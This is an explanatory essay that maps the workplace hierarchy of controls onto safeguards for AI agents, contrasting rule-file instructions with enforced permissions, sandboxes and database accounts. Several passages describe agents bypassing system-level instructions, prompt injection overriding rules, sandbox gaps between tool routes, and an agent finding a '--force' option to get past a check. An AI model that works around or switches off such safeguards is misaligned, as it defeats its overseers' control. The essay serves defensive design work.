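# Administrative and engineering controls for AI agents: applying the workplace hierarchy of controls to agent safety rules

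## The workplace hierarchy of controls and the parts of an AI agent

Occupational-safety specialists use the hierarchy of controls to choose how to protect workers from a hazard. It ranks removing the hazard first, barriers lower, and rules, warnings and protective gear last. The choice between a rule and a barrier also arises with AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop and act through tools such as a browser, a database or a shell (a program that runs typed commands).

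A sign beside a stamping press that reads "do not reach into the press" protects the operator's hand only when the operator remembers and obeys it. A fixed guard over the opening keeps the hand out even when the operator forgets or ignores the sign. In a fact sheet on amputations, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA, 2012) acknowledges that training and work practices can help, but it recommends safeguarding as the best protection against stationary machinery, with guards that workers cannot bypass, remove or tamper with.

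A company faces a similar choice when it gives an agent access to its database. It can write "never delete production data" (the live records the business runs on) in the agent's instructions, which protects the records only as long as the model complies. It can also give the agent a database account without permission to delete, so that the database rejects any delete command the model produces, whatever the reason.

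### The five levels

*Hierarchy of Controls*, the current guidance from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), ranks five levels of control by preference. Most of the examples below come from that guidance. The reach pole and the warning sign come from *Hazard and Risk*, a fact sheet from the Canadian Centre for Occupational Health and Safety (CCOHS).

1. Elimination removes the hazard altogether. A window cleaner who uses a reach pole from the ground no longer works at height.
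2. Substitution replaces the hazard with something less dangerous that does the same job. A print shop switches from solvent-based to plant-based inks.
3. An engineering control is a barrier or design feature that limits harm without relying on anyone to follow a rule. The press guard is one, and so is ventilation that draws off fumes.
4. An administrative control is a procedure, warning, training course or work rule that protects only if people follow it. Warning signs belong here, as does job rotation, which shortens each worker's time near the hazard.
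5. Personal protective equipment (PPE) is gear that the person at risk wears, such as a respirator or a hard hat.

NIOSH says the top three levels are more effective because they control exposure "without significant human interaction". Administrative controls and PPE require continuing effort from workers and supervisors. Whether injury data support this explanation is a separate question.

The levels also differ in when they are practical. NIOSH observes that elimination and substitution are often the hardest measures to fit into an existing process, but may be the simplest and cheapest while the process is still being designed. A substitute can also turn out to be harmful. *Preventing Illness and Injury in the Workplace* (1985), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, gives the example of carbon tetrachloride, a solvent that industry adopted in place of petroleum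 naphtha and that proved toxic. By 1985, some of its replacements were also suspected of being harmful.

Not every barrier is a good one, and NIOSH lists five marks of the most effective engineering controls:

- They are part of the original design of the equipment.
- They remove or block the hazard at its source, before it reaches the worker.
- They prevent users from modifying or interfering with them.
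- They need little action from the user.
- They do not hinder the work or make it harder.

The requirement that a guard not hinder the work matters because an operator whose guard slows every cycle has a reason to take it off. A guard that gets in the way therefore needs much stronger protection against tampering. In its fact sheet, OSHA accordingly asks for guards that leave the operator's view clear and let people get on with the job. NIOSH notes that engineering controls can cost more at the outset than rules or gear but tend to cost less to run, especially where one control protects many workers.

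The ranking gives the order in which an employer should consider measures, and an employer can use more than one. CCOHS describes a crew that replaces a ladder with a scissor lift (substitution), trains its workers to use the lift (administrative control) and has them wear a harness (PPE). NIOSH likewise expects employers to provide PPE while better controls are still under development, or where those controls leave too much exposure. The Office of Technology Assessment argues that enclosing a process leaves respirators as a backup if the enclosure fails, while relying on respirators from the start leaves no backup.

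Safety bodies divide and rank the levels differently. CCOHS cites a Canadian standard that puts alarms and warning signs in their own level, between engineering and administrative controls. OSHA has ranked administrative controls equally with engineering controls for some hazards, including noise. PPE stays at the bottom in all these versions.

### Where the ranking came from

The Office of Technology Assessment traces the idea through several decades of American industrial hygiene, the field concerned with dust, fumes and other workplace exposures. In 1938 the American Standards Association issued a standard for protective equipment, with commentary stating that it was "obviously better to remove the hazard" than to protect the worker against it. Its example was granite cutting, where an exhaust system that carries off the dust is preferable to a mask that filters it. A 1947 textbook recommended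 control features "engineered into the structure and machinery" and called respirators a last line of defence.

The preference then became a rule. A 1969 standard from the association's successor, the American National Standards Institute, made the primary objective keeping the air clean by engineering means as far as feasible. It reserved respirators for when such means were not feasible or while an employer was installing them. OSHA copied that paragraph of the standard word for word into its first regulations in 1971, which gave it legal force.

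Most of this history concerns the air people breathe. The National Safety Council, a private American organization, published a similar four-step list for injuries: eliminate the hazard, enclose or guard it at its source, train people to avoid it, and prescribe protective equipment. The list has no separate step for substitution.

The Office of Technology Assessment also states the principle differently from NIOSH, as a rule to control the hazard as close to its source as possible. It describes a hazard travelling from a source along a path to a worker. Closeness to the source and independence from human effort are separate reasons for the ranking, though they usually favour the same measures. A respirator does badly on both because it sits at the worker's face and works only if the worker wears it properly.

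The dispute has mainly been about cost. In 1983 OSHA asked for public comment on whether employers might rely more on respirators. Employers largely favoured the change, and labour unions opposed it. OSHA estimated that meeting its lead standard would cost one group of industries nearly $130 million a year with engineering controls and about $78 million with respirators. Those figures left out any productivity lost from working in a respirator, which OSHA could not estimate.

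### What an AI agent consists of

The model is the central part of an agent. It takes in text and produces text. *How tool use works*, developer documentation from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". It produces a structured request that other code carries out.

That other code belongs to the harness, the ordinary software that surrounds the model, passes it text, runs its tool calls and can refuse them. Anthropic's glossary for its coding agent, Claude Code, calls Claude Code the harness and Claude the model inside it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) uses "harness" in the same way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

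A tool is an operation that the harness offers to the model, such as running a shell command, editing a file or searching the web. The model receives the tool's name, a description and the required format for its arguments, but not the code behind the tool, which might just read a file or might connect to a payment system.

Many tools are of little use without a credential, which is a key, token or password that lets its holder use a system. An agent often works with its user's credentials. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code can run any command the user could run from the terminal. If the user's machine holds a saved login for the production database, a command from the agent may also use that login. The model need not see the login, because the program that runs the command can supply it.

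Bolin describes the context window as the maximum number of tokens (the small units into which software splits text) that the model can handle in one call, counting input and output together. The window must hold everything the model uses apart from what it learned in training: the instructions, the conversation so far, file contents and the results of earlier tool calls. When a long task fills the window, the harness replaces the conversation with a shorter version, a step that engineers call compaction. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may get lost, and it advises users to keep lasting rules in a file.

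Instructions reach the context window by several routes. The system prompt is text that the harness sends ahead of the conversation with every request. Rule files, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, hold standing instructions that people write for a project. Claude Code passes the contents of CLAUDE.md to the model as a message after the system prompt, and it rereads the project's main rule file from disk after compaction. Codex labels each item in the prompt with a role indicating how much weight it should have. Bolin lists the roles, from most to least weight, as system, developer, user and assistant, and says the user's standing instructions enter at the user level.

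Tool results enter the same context window as the rules, so the model may treat text in a web page or file as an instruction. Planting such text on purpose is an attack called prompt injection.

### The path of one tool call

Suppose a user asks an agent to clear old test records from a database, and the project's rule file contains the sentence "never delete production data". One pass through the loop goes roughly like this:

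1. The harness assembles the prompt from the system prompt, the tool definitions, the rule file and the user's message, and sends it to the model.
2. The model generates its output token by token. The output is either a message to the user or a tool call, here a request to run a shell command that deletes a table. Nothing has yet happened to the database.
3. The harness reads the request and checks it against its settings.
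4. If the request passes, the harness runs the command. The operating system may confine the command to a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files, programs and network addresses it can reach. The database then checks the credential that comes with the command.
5. The harness adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message with no further tool call.

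The written rule acts at step 2, as part of the text from which the model generates its output. It makes some requests more likely and others less likely. Anthropic's documentation describes rule files as "context, not enforced configuration" and does not guarantee strict compliance. Once the model has emitted the delete command, the rule can no longer affect that call, because nothing in the basic loop compares the finished request with the rule. Some harnesses do add a second model that reviews requests before they run.

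Enforced limits act mainly at steps 3 and 4, after the request is made. Claude Code first runs any hooks, handlers that users attach to fixed points in the loop, and then applies its permission rules. A hook can block a call, but a hook's approval does not exempt the call from rules that deny it or require a person's consent, as Anthropic explains in its guide for developers. According to Anthropic's page on permissions, permission rules "are enforced by Claude Code, not by the model", while instructions in a prompt or rule file shape only what the model tries to do.

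Some enforced limits take effect before the model calls a tool. If a user denies Claude Code a whole tool, the harness removes it from the model's context. A narrower rule, such as one against commands that begin with "rm" (the Unix command for deleting files), leaves the shell tool available and blocks matching calls when the model makes them.

Codex uses both a written description and an enforced limit for the same boundary. Bolin explains that the harness gives the model a message describing the sandbox, including its file permissions and network access. The operating system enforces the sandbox. It would still do so if a developer deleted the message, though the model would presumably run into the limits more often. The message would be only a written rule if the developer kept it but switched off the sandbox.

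An enforced limit holds regardless of the model's output, but only on the routes it covers. According to OpenAI's documentation, the Codex sandbox covers programs that a shell command starts. It does not cover tools from outside servers, which Bolin says must enforce their own guardrails. According to the University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code, the built-in file tools and the shell reach the same files by different paths, and a control on one path does not automatically cover the other. A database account without delete permission avoids this gap because the database checks every delete command, whichever tool sends it, provided the agent cannot get hold of a more powerful account.

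## Evidence for the ranking in workplaces and hospitals

The ranking of controls began as professional judgement. In 1985 Ralph Barnett, an engineer and early proponent of ranking safeguards, wrote that the hierarchy "was born out of consensus, not research" and that numerous counterexamples disprove its general validity (quoted in *Navigating the “Safety Hierarchy”*, in the trade magazine In Compliance). *What is a safety ‘control’?*, a 2026 systematic review by Raheemy, Sherratt and Hallowell, cites a 1986 critique by Barnett and Brickman and a 2020 study by Barnett. In the 2020 study, Barnett analysed 66 publications dating from 1952 onward, containing 21 versions of the hierarchy, and concluded that each version, including the order of its steps, came mainly from consensus or speculation. Raheemy and colleagues agree that the hierarchy rests more on consensus than on data.

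A rule of thumb can still be right, and researchers have since collected injury data that bear on this one.

### Injury studies

*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) covers 100 studies of 120 safety measures, found in a literature search that ended in July 2015. Sixteen were randomized trials, 30 measured a group before and after a change and compared it with a control group, and 54 repeatedly measured outcomes such as injuries. The reviewers rated about a third of the studies as high quality and a quarter as moderate.

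Many of the results are odds ratios, the odds of injury with the measure divided by the odds without it. A value below 1 means fewer injuries. If the 95% interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no effect.

| Measure | Follow-up | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering controls, before-and-after studies with controls | up to 12 months | 0.28 (0.10–0.75) |
| Safety needles, one randomized trial | up to 12 months | 0.72 (0.29–1.83) |
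| Teaching and education | up to 12 months | 0.90 (0.56–1.46) |
| Group discussions among drivers, one study | 12 to 36 months | 0.53 (0.36–0.77) |
| Physical training | up to 12 months | 1.04 (0.75–1.44) |
| Enforcement of safety law | over 36 months | 0.96 (0.93–0.98) |

Dyreborg and colleagues conclude that engineering controls reduce injuries more than other approaches do, and that training does not work without other efforts. They consider this consistent with the hierarchy.

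The evidence for the conclusion is weaker than the size of the review suggests. The figure of 0.28 pools only two studies, one of a safer container for used needles and one of a safer box cutter, and the box cutter result was not statistically significant. The group discussions are also hard to fit into a simple ranking. Drivers at a Swedish telephone company met three times in small groups to talk about road safety, and their odds of an accident were about half those of a matched control group. Management had agreed to follow up the drivers' suggestions, so the discussions may not have been the only cause. The reviewers also worried that the programme had changed how drivers reported accidents.

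The more useful finding is about "decision-to-use", the reviewers' term for whether a worker has to choose the safer option each time. Two hospitals trained their staff on safer needle devices and then removed the old ones. Needlestick injuries fell by 51% in one and by 80% in the other. A Texas hospital introduced safety syringes but left the older devices within reach, and injuries fell by 22%. These were different hospitals with different devices, so the comparison is only suggestive. A randomized trial tested the idea more directly by comparing a conventional catheter, one with a safety device the user had to trigger, and one with a safety device that triggered automatically. The automatic version gave the best protection against blood splashes, although the reviewers could not calculate the size of the effect.

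Equipment for lifting patients may not reduce injuries if staff rarely use it. After three care facilities installed ceiling lifts, injuries declined over four years. Two other hospitals bought mobile lifts, but staff seldom used them. One saw no change in injuries. The other recorded a drop, which the reviewers thought more likely to reflect a new policy that charged each clinical unit for its injuries and so discouraged reporting.

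The pooled figures do not establish whether engineering controls work better when they need no action from the worker. Across the studies with repeated measurements, controls that need action had an odds ratio of 0.55 and those that need none had 0.58. The two estimates are practically the same, and the automatic controls merely have the narrower interval, but Dyreborg and colleagues read this as a sign that automatic controls work better. The case for "decision-to-use" depends on the individual comparisons.

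The review is also a weaker test of the five levels than it first appears, because the reviewers grouped measures differently. They combined elimination and substitution with engineering controls. One of their strongest results, an odds ratio of 0.27 when logging companies replaced some chainsaw work with tree-cutting machines, came from a substitution. They found almost no evidence on administrative controls as such and called it insufficient. They put safety training, which NIOSH would count as administrative, in a separate category of behavioural measures.

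Dyreborg and colleagues counted double surgical gloves and a new firefighters' uniform as engineering controls, though both are protective gear that workers wear. Double gloving cut the odds of a perforated glove barrier by about two thirds, and leg burns fell sharply after New York firefighters changed uniform. Head burns also fell by 40% over the same period, which the uniform cannot explain, so the fires themselves may have differed. The data therefore support the broad claim that changing the equipment works better than trying to change people's behaviour. They do not show that substitution beats a barrier, or that protective gear belongs at the bottom of the hierarchy.

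### Locks and tags

US law applies the distinction between a barrier and a warning to the switch that cuts a machine's power. OSHA's standard *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* (2019), first issued in 1989, covers servicing and maintenance during which a machine could start unexpectedly or release stored energy and hurt someone.

A mechanic who has to reach into a conveyor cuts the power at a breaker and must then stop anyone from switching it back on. A padlock holds the breaker in the off position, while a tag warns people to leave it alone. NOAA's *Control of Hazardous Energy*, a training course from the US ocean and weather agency, describes tags as warning devices that lack "the physical restraint of a lock".

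OSHA requires employers to use a tag when a breaker or valve cannot take a lock. If it can take one, the employer may use a tag instead only if the tagging programme protects employees as well as locking would, according to ISHN's *OSHA The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout) 1910.147*, a trade-press summary. New or overhauled equipment must be able to take a lock, so fewer machines should depend on tags as employers replace old ones.

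Tags also bring extra duties. Only the person who attached a tag may remove it. Employers must teach everyone concerned that a tag is not a physical restraint and that nobody may ignore or bypass it. The tag must be legible and made of material that survives the conditions on site.

A lock also depends on people, since someone has to fit it to the right breaker and check that the machine has no power. Raheemy and colleagues report Hallowell's definition of a "direct control" as one that targets a high-energy source, prevents serious injury when people install, verify and use it properly, and keeps working when someone makes an unintentional mistake during the job, unless the mistake involves the control itself. Lockout meets this definition. The mechanic can still fit the lock wrongly, but once it is fitted correctly, a distracted colleague cannot start the conveyor by accident, whereas a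 tag works only if every colleague who passes the breaker reads it and complies.

The standard is a regulator's judgement about locks and tags. It does not measure how many injuries each prevents.

### Bypassed guards

Workers often remove or disable machine guards on purpose. For *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006), Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 safety experts in Germany and examined about 200 machines in detail. According to DGUV, the German social accident insurance association, the experts estimated that people had tampered with the protective devices on at least 37% of stationary industrial machines, either permanently or temporarily. Their reasons for tampering included making the work simpler or faster.

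A later survey, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, collected answers from 839 people between 2020 and 2022, most of them safety professionals. On average, they estimated that 27.2% of machines had defeated safeguards. On 10% of machines the safeguard was permanently out of action, which also endangers people who do not know about it. The drop from 37% is not a measured trend, because both figures are experts' estimates and DGUV recruited its respondents through trade fairs, journals and social media. The drop may still be real, and 57.3% of respondents thought the practice had declined over the previous decade.

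The survey tells us more about which guards people defeat and when. About 45% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, such as doors that stop the machine when opened, compared with 32% for fixed guards and 15% for devices such as light barriers. According to DGUV, people defeat light barriers and similar devices less often because they get in the way less. People most often defeated guards during troubleshooting (63%), setup (52%) and repair (51%), when a worker needs to watch the machine move at close range and the manufacturer may not have provided a safe way to do so.

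About half the respondents knew of a case in which a superior was aware that a safeguard had been defeated. Respondents estimated that safeguards were defeated on 33% of machines where managers tolerated the practice, and on 22.9% elsewhere. In EUROGIP's *Germany handling of machine safety devices in question*, Stefan Otto argues that supervisors are the best protection until every workplace has guards that are both user-friendly and tamper-proof. His argument implies that, until then, engineering controls need administrative controls to keep them in place.

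*Playing Dangerously with Fire* (Hofmann, 2022) reports that safety experts attribute around a quarter of accidents on stationary machines solely to defeated protective devices. The surveys undermine the assumption that a barrier stays in place once installed. But these figures do not show that guards belong below rules in the ranking, because DGUV did not ask how often workers skip written procedures, and that rate could easily be higher.

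### Disputes about how to use the ranking

The hierarchy doesn't specify when a lower level of control is good enough. In Compliance raises this as a problem for manufacturers, who have to decide whether a redesign is worth its cost or a guard and a label are enough. The magazine's examples support different conclusions. Disposable lighters carried a warning to keep them away from children, but adults ignored it, and the industry eventually made the lighters harder to light. Chainsaws came with a guard over the tip to prevent kickback, but the guard made certain cuts impossible, so users took it off and often did not put it back.

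Electrical transformers in gardens and car parks are a harder case because the boxes have to contain high voltage and engineers need to open them. After several accidents involving small children, manufacturers made the boxes harder to get into and added a label to frighten children away. The writer knows of no child hurt by a box with that label and credits it with much of the success. This may overstate the label's effect, since the better-secured boxes would have reduced accidents anyway.

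Barnett also objected that a car or an aircraft has hundreds of hazards that nobody can eliminate or guard against. A manufacturer could write a warning for each that would work on its own, but so many warnings would make one another ineffective.

Professional bodies have responded by treating the hierarchy more loosely. *The Hierarchy of Controls as a Risk Management Tool* (Johnson, 2024), a white paper from AIHA, the American industrial hygiene association, treats NIOSH's pyramid as one version of a flexible concept. It includes tools for comparing costs and benefits and describes how to combine several controls when a design change is not possible. It still ranks warnings, procedures and protective equipment lowest.

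### The transfer to hospitals

Hospitals have borrowed the ranking from industry. After a serious incident, staff often carry out a root cause analysis, a structured inquiry into why it happened, and propose actions to prevent a repeat. Researchers and safety specialists then use some version of the hierarchy to grade those actions, typically as strong, intermediate or weak, and most turn out weak. Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2018), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, cite a systematic review of such analyses in which 78% of the actions were administrative and only 3.3% eliminated a hazard.

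Liberati and colleagues wanted to know whether hospitals would choose differently if they looked for hazards before anything went wrong. They studied clinical teams at four British hospitals that had trained in a method for doing this. Two of the teams worked on medication safety, one on sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection) and one on blood clots. Together they planned 42 controls, which two of the researchers sorted independently into NIOSH's levels:

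- One was a substitution, the replacement of several kinds of pump for preventing blood clots with a single standard device.
- Six were engineering controls, including prescribing software that would not release a prescription until a pharmacist had checked it.
- The other 35 were administrative. They included training, structured handovers, clearer roles and a trolley that kept equipment for treating sepsis in one place.

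The researchers did not measure whether any of the 42 controls made patients safer. They counted the kinds of controls clinical teams chose, and the results could mean either that hospitals are poor at designing controls or that the hierarchy is a poor guide to what hospitals need. Liberati and colleagues lean towards the second explanation and say that applying the hierarchy directly "lacks validity and usefulness" in clinical settings.

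They argue, in part, that the categories are too coarse. "Training" covers both a lecture and an immersive team simulation, so both count as weak even though they are unlikely to have the same effect. Controls can also be hard to sort, and the two researchers initially disagreed on about one in seven.

They also argue that a control has to fit its hazard. If staff make mistakes because they do not know a procedure, teaching them may do more than new equipment. They object that the hierarchy leaves out the factors that decide whether a control lasts on a ward, such as support from senior managers and influential clinicians. They prefer schemes that list types of control without ranking them. They do see some use for the hierarchy as a prompt for ideas, and cite work by Card and colleagues in which prompts based on types of control helped people come up with more, and more varied, options.

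The objection about fit seems the strongest, and it helps reconcile this study with the needle research, which also took place in hospitals but favoured engineering controls. A sheath over a needle prevents unwanted contact with it, but late treatment of sepsis is a failure to notice something and act on it, which no guard can block. Teams working on sepsis were therefore always likely to end up with training, checks and better-organized equipment. The objection about coarse categories is also fair, but it is a stronger argument against sorting controls by label than against preferring controls that work without anyone's cooperation.

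### Implications for a further transfer

None of these studies involved AI agents, so any application to agents is an argument by analogy. Nobody can use an odds ratio from a needle study to estimate the benefit of a sandbox. The best-supported part to borrow is the "decision-to-use" test, which is whether a safeguard still works when nobody chooses to cooperate with it. That test is a better guide than the name of a control's level. For example, a mobile patient lift is called an engineering control, but it protects no one unless staff choose to use it.

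The needle studies also suggest checking whether the less safe option is still available after a safer one is introduced. The Texas hospital bought safety syringes but kept the old ones. Similarly, an administrator might create a restricted database account for an agent but leave a login with full rights on the same machine.

The German surveys are mainly relevant to the people who run agents. A developer whose sandbox blocks routine work has the same motive to switch it off as a fitter has to disable the interlock on a machine door, and troubleshooting is a likely time to do this. Estimates of how well a sandbox protects should therefore account for how often people will turn it off.

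The evidence for the finer ordering is much weaker. The injury data do not show that substitution generally works better than a barrier, or that every written procedure has little effect. Experience in hospitals also shows that the choice of control depends on the kind of failure. For example, an enforced limit can stop an agent from deleting a table but cannot make it notice that last night's backup failed. For that sort of hazard, an instruction or a checking routine may be the best control available.

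## Sorting agent safeguards into the five levels

Few people have tried to apply the hierarchy of controls to software, and most of them wanted to protect systems from human engineers or to protect workers from automated machinery. Their work still helps sort the safeguards on an AI agent, because an engineer at a terminal and an agent with a shell tool can delete the same database with the same command.

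### Earlier transfers to software and AI

Hillel Wayne, who trains companies in mathematical methods for checking software, once deleted a production database by accident. Wayne was then a junior developer with two terminal windows open, one connected to production and one to a local machine, and ran a query in the wrong window. Wayne, in *The Hierarchy of Controls (or how to stop devs from dropping prod)*, takes that accident through all five levels:

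- Elimination would mean having no production environment or no database, which Wayne considers impractical. The level is mainly useful as a prompt to ask whether the dangerous thing is necessary.
- Substitution could mean connecting the engineer to a read replica, a copy on which delete commands have no effect. It could also mean a database that never erases anything and stores each deletion as a new entry, which a later entry can reverse.
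- Engineering controls include permissions that forbid dropping the database, automatic logouts, and monitoring good enough that nobody needs to log in to production.
- Administrative controls include training videos, a rule of one open terminal at a time, and a policy that juniors stay out of production.
- PPE has no good counterpart. The closest example is a red background on production terminals.

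Wayne distinguishes engineering controls, which take effort to break, from administrative controls, which take effort to follow, so people who are rushed or forgetful will fail to follow them. A policy against logging in to production depends on every junior remembering it. If the juniors have no login keys, one who forgets the policy just gets an error message.

Some controls are hard to classify as either engineering or administrative. A script that asks the user to type "y" before it drops a database does little to protect someone who types "y" all day on a test machine. Asking for the database's full name is much stronger, because a user who types "local" out of habit can't drop the production database. Wayne reports a long discussion about which category this second kind of prompt belongs to, and thinks either answer is reasonable.

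Wayne also argues that software is unusually well suited to engineering controls. A hydraulic press lets a hand in unless someone adds a guard, whereas software can do harm only if someone built that capability, and they can often build it differently at little cost. At one company, the rule "only deploy off-peak" became a check in the deployment script, which stopped with an error at busy times. This seems to apply at least as well to agents, since an agent can act only through tools and accounts that somebody gave it. The argument also weakens the cost objection that employers raised against engineering controls in industry. However, Wayne warns that strict access rules could slow down an engineer trying to fix an outage.

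Lukas Schwab, who has worked on several software teams, applies the hierarchy to the meetings in which engineers decide what to change after a failure. Many teams follow "defence in depth", which means adding several layers of protection in case one fails. Schwab thinks this is a sound principle, but sees three problems when teams follow it without a ranking:

- Teams look for something to add that makes the failure less likely, and overlook the option of removing its cause. They try to secure sensitive data that they could simply stop keeping.
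- They count layers without asking how strong each one is. Schwab treats anything that engineers must read, learn in training or enforce in code review as administrative.
- They rely on automated monitoring as the last layer, although an alert protects nothing unless someone responds to it.

Schwab recommends tagging every proposed control with its level, so that a plan made up entirely of administrative controls is easy to recognise. This advice is based on professional experience, and Schwab has no data on whether tagged plans prevent more failures. The hospital research gives some reason for caution, since a mostly administrative plan may sometimes suit the hazard.

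*You vs. the Robot Factory* (Sadowski, 2025) proposes a science of "algorithmic hygiene", modelled on industrial hygiene, to protect workers whose workplaces use trained algorithms. Its examples are a self-driving forklift, a ventilation system that uses cameras and chemical sensors, and software that instructs workers through a chatbot. John Sadowski, a scientist who works on the health effects of new technologies, based the framework on an informal literature review and conversations with specialists, and presents it as a starting point for discussion.

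Sadowski argues that an algorithm has no physical substance and so cannot create a new physical hazard, though it can change the risk from an existing one. A forklift can hit someone whether a person or an algorithm is driving, so a safety specialist can assess much of the risk with familiar methods, without understanding the algorithm. Both ideas carry over to agents. For example, an administrator can list everything an agent's database account can delete without knowing anything about the model.

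Sadowski also separates controls that the employer can apply through work design from those that only the software's developer can apply. A company that uses an agent can change the agent's rules and permissions but usually cannot retrain the model.

On elimination, Sadowski asks whether the algorithm is needed. For example, a laser curtain or a door switch might be safer than a camera system that shuts off dangerous machinery when it recognises a person entering the area. NIOSH researchers have also considered eliminating AI risks before a system enters the workplace. According to a summary from the CDC, NIOSH's parent agency, this fits the principle of preventing harm through design, but employers and safety practitioners would struggle to acquire the skills to verify that a system is safe. The summary describes alternatives, including joint evaluations with developers, independent audits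 and certification, but does not sort AI safeguards into the five levels.

### Rankings in official texts

The US Department of Defense ranks safeguards in *MIL-STD-882E*, its system safety standard from 2012. The standard defines a hazard broadly enough to include damage to equipment and property as well as injury, which brings it closer to the database case than most workplace rules are. According to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD 882E System Safety*, a guide to defence purchasing, programmes must also assess hazards from autonomy and artificial intelligence as part of the same process. The standard lists five approaches in order of decreasing effectiveness:

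1. Choose a design or material that removes the hazard altogether.
2. Change the design to make an accident less likely or less severe.
3. Add engineered features or devices, which in general interrupt the accident as it unfolds or reduce its risk.
4. Add warning devices that alert people to the danger.
5. Use signs, procedures, training and PPE.

This ordering gives warning devices their own level and merges administrative controls with PPE. Under this ordering, the programme should avoid relying on the lowest level alone (signs, procedures, training and PPE) if an accident could kill or permanently disable someone, or cause a loss of $1 million or more.

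The standard also grades how likely an accident is, from "frequent" down to "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million. Below that is "eliminated", for hazards that are no longer present. Training, warnings and protective equipment cannot move a hazard into that last grade. Similarly, if a model obeyed a rule in millions of trials, a developer might call a violation improbable but not eliminated, because the model would still be able to break the rule.

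The European Union's AI Act contains a looser ordering. *Article 9*, as it stood in the European Commission's online copy in July 2026, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to use design and development to eliminate or reduce the risks they identify, "in as far as technically feasible". Where appropriate, they must add mitigation and control measures for risks they cannot eliminate. They must also give information, and where appropriate training, to deployers, the organisations that use the system.

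The article clearly puts design before mitigation, because mitigation measures deal with the risks that design could not remove. It is less clear about where information ranks, since providers must supply it in any case and the article does not call it the least effective measure. The remaining risk must be acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

These duties do not apply yet because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect in July 2026, postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the original date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education and credit assessment, was 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for those systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. A shop's customer-support agent would probably not count as high-risk.

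Both texts leave unclear where a system prompt ranks. A provider who writes "never delete records" into the prompt is arguably doing design and development, which would put the instruction in the AI Act's preferred group. The military standard defines software to include "procedures, rules" and documentation as well as programs, but it ranks procedures last. A company could therefore call a prompt instruction a design measure, even though it works like a procedure.

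### Guidance written for agents

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) is joint advice from cybersecurity agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The US National Security Agency announced it on 30 April (NSA, 2026). One list in the advice recommends explicit "do-not-do" rules, deny lists, safety policies enforced at the interface to other software, and constraints that "agents cannot override". The agencies do not rank these measures or say that the rules are weaker than the others.

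They do give reasons for a ranking. They warn that agents may bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives, and they say that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. They also suggest a form of elimination. Before automating a repetitive task, an organisation should consider cutting back or dropping the process, which may carry less risk than using an agent. However, the advice consists of dozens of recommendations under headings such as design, deployment and operation. An organisation that started with the easy ones could end up with many written rules and few barriers, which is the outcome Schwab warns about.

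*Four security principles for agentic AI systems* summarises the response of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, to a US government request for information from January 2026. AWS says organisations should start with deterministic controls, which give the same result every time, and place them outside the agent's reasoning. It advises against relying on the agent's own judgement or on instructions in a prompt to enforce security. Its reasons are that a model's output is probabilistic and that prompt injection can override the model's instructions.

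AWS sells tools for building such controls, and it supports the principle with reasoning rather than measurements. It also claims that nobody can bypass the controls by manipulating the model. The gaps in the Codex sandbox show that this is true only if the controls cover every route to the data.

Specialists from AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, take the same position in a chapter of a SANS eBook, which AWS's *Agentic security* introduces. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports the chapter's central claim as "The model is never the control". The chapter considers an agent whose prompt tells it to show each user only the records that the user may see. Someone could talk the agent into revealing more, so the chapter recommends limiting the database query to the user's own permissions, so that forbidden records never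 reach the model. It also recommends refusing every tool call that a policy does not specifically allow, and keeping backups where the agent's credentials cannot reach them.

AWS's *Balancing speed and safety*, which advises on coding agents, gives written rules a larger role. It labels each control as deterministic, non-deterministic or human. The non-deterministic controls include "steering documents", files of security requirements that the agent reads at the start of a session. AWS says these make secure code more likely but do not guarantee it, and it pairs them with automatic scans that can stop a release. Yet it advises teams to start with steering documents and written specifications because, it says, they have the highest impact for the least effort.

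A difference in hazards explains the apparent conflict with the principle of starting from deterministic controls. A coding agent that ignores a rule about encryption produces a flawed draft that a scan can still catch before release, while an agent that ignores a rule about deletion may have destroyed the data by the time anyone looks. Written rules are easy to add, and starting with them is more reasonable when another safeguard can catch a mistake before it causes harm.

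### A test for sorting safeguards

Most of these safeguards can be sorted by whether they would still hold if the model ignored them. This test is an inference from Wayne's point about effort and AWS's preference for controls outside the model. None of these sources states it explicitly, although AWS comes close in a post on access permissions, where it tells developers to assume that an agent can do anything its entitlements allow.

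The test is whether anything in the harness or the target system stops a forbidden tool call, or limits its effect, once the model has produced it. If nothing does, the safeguard is administrative. If something does, and it works without anyone's cooperation, the safeguard belongs at one of the top three levels. It is elimination if the agent no longer has any access to the dangerous thing, substitution if the agent works with a less dangerous version, and an engineering control if a barrier separates the agent from the danger.

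For agents, a test that asks about the model ignoring a rule works better than one that asks about effort. Wayne's junior developer fails to follow a policy because following it takes attention. A model might break a rule because compaction removed it from the context window, other text outweighed it, or an attacker planted a competing instruction. The test gives the same answer in each case, so a developer can sort the safeguard without knowing why the model might fail.

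Some safeguards have both a reliable and an unreliable part. AWS lists the loading of steering files as deterministic and the steering documents as non-deterministic. The software may load the file every time, but the model can still produce code that violates its instructions. A steering document is therefore an administrative control, even when the software loads it reliably.

The test has two weaknesses. The first is that it covers a model that disregards a safeguard but not one that works around it. Wayne's deployment script had a "--force" option that overrode the check. The script would stop an agent that had forgotten the rule about busy hours, but an agent that read the script could find and use the option. A developer should therefore also ask whether the agent can switch off or avoid the safeguard with the access it already has.

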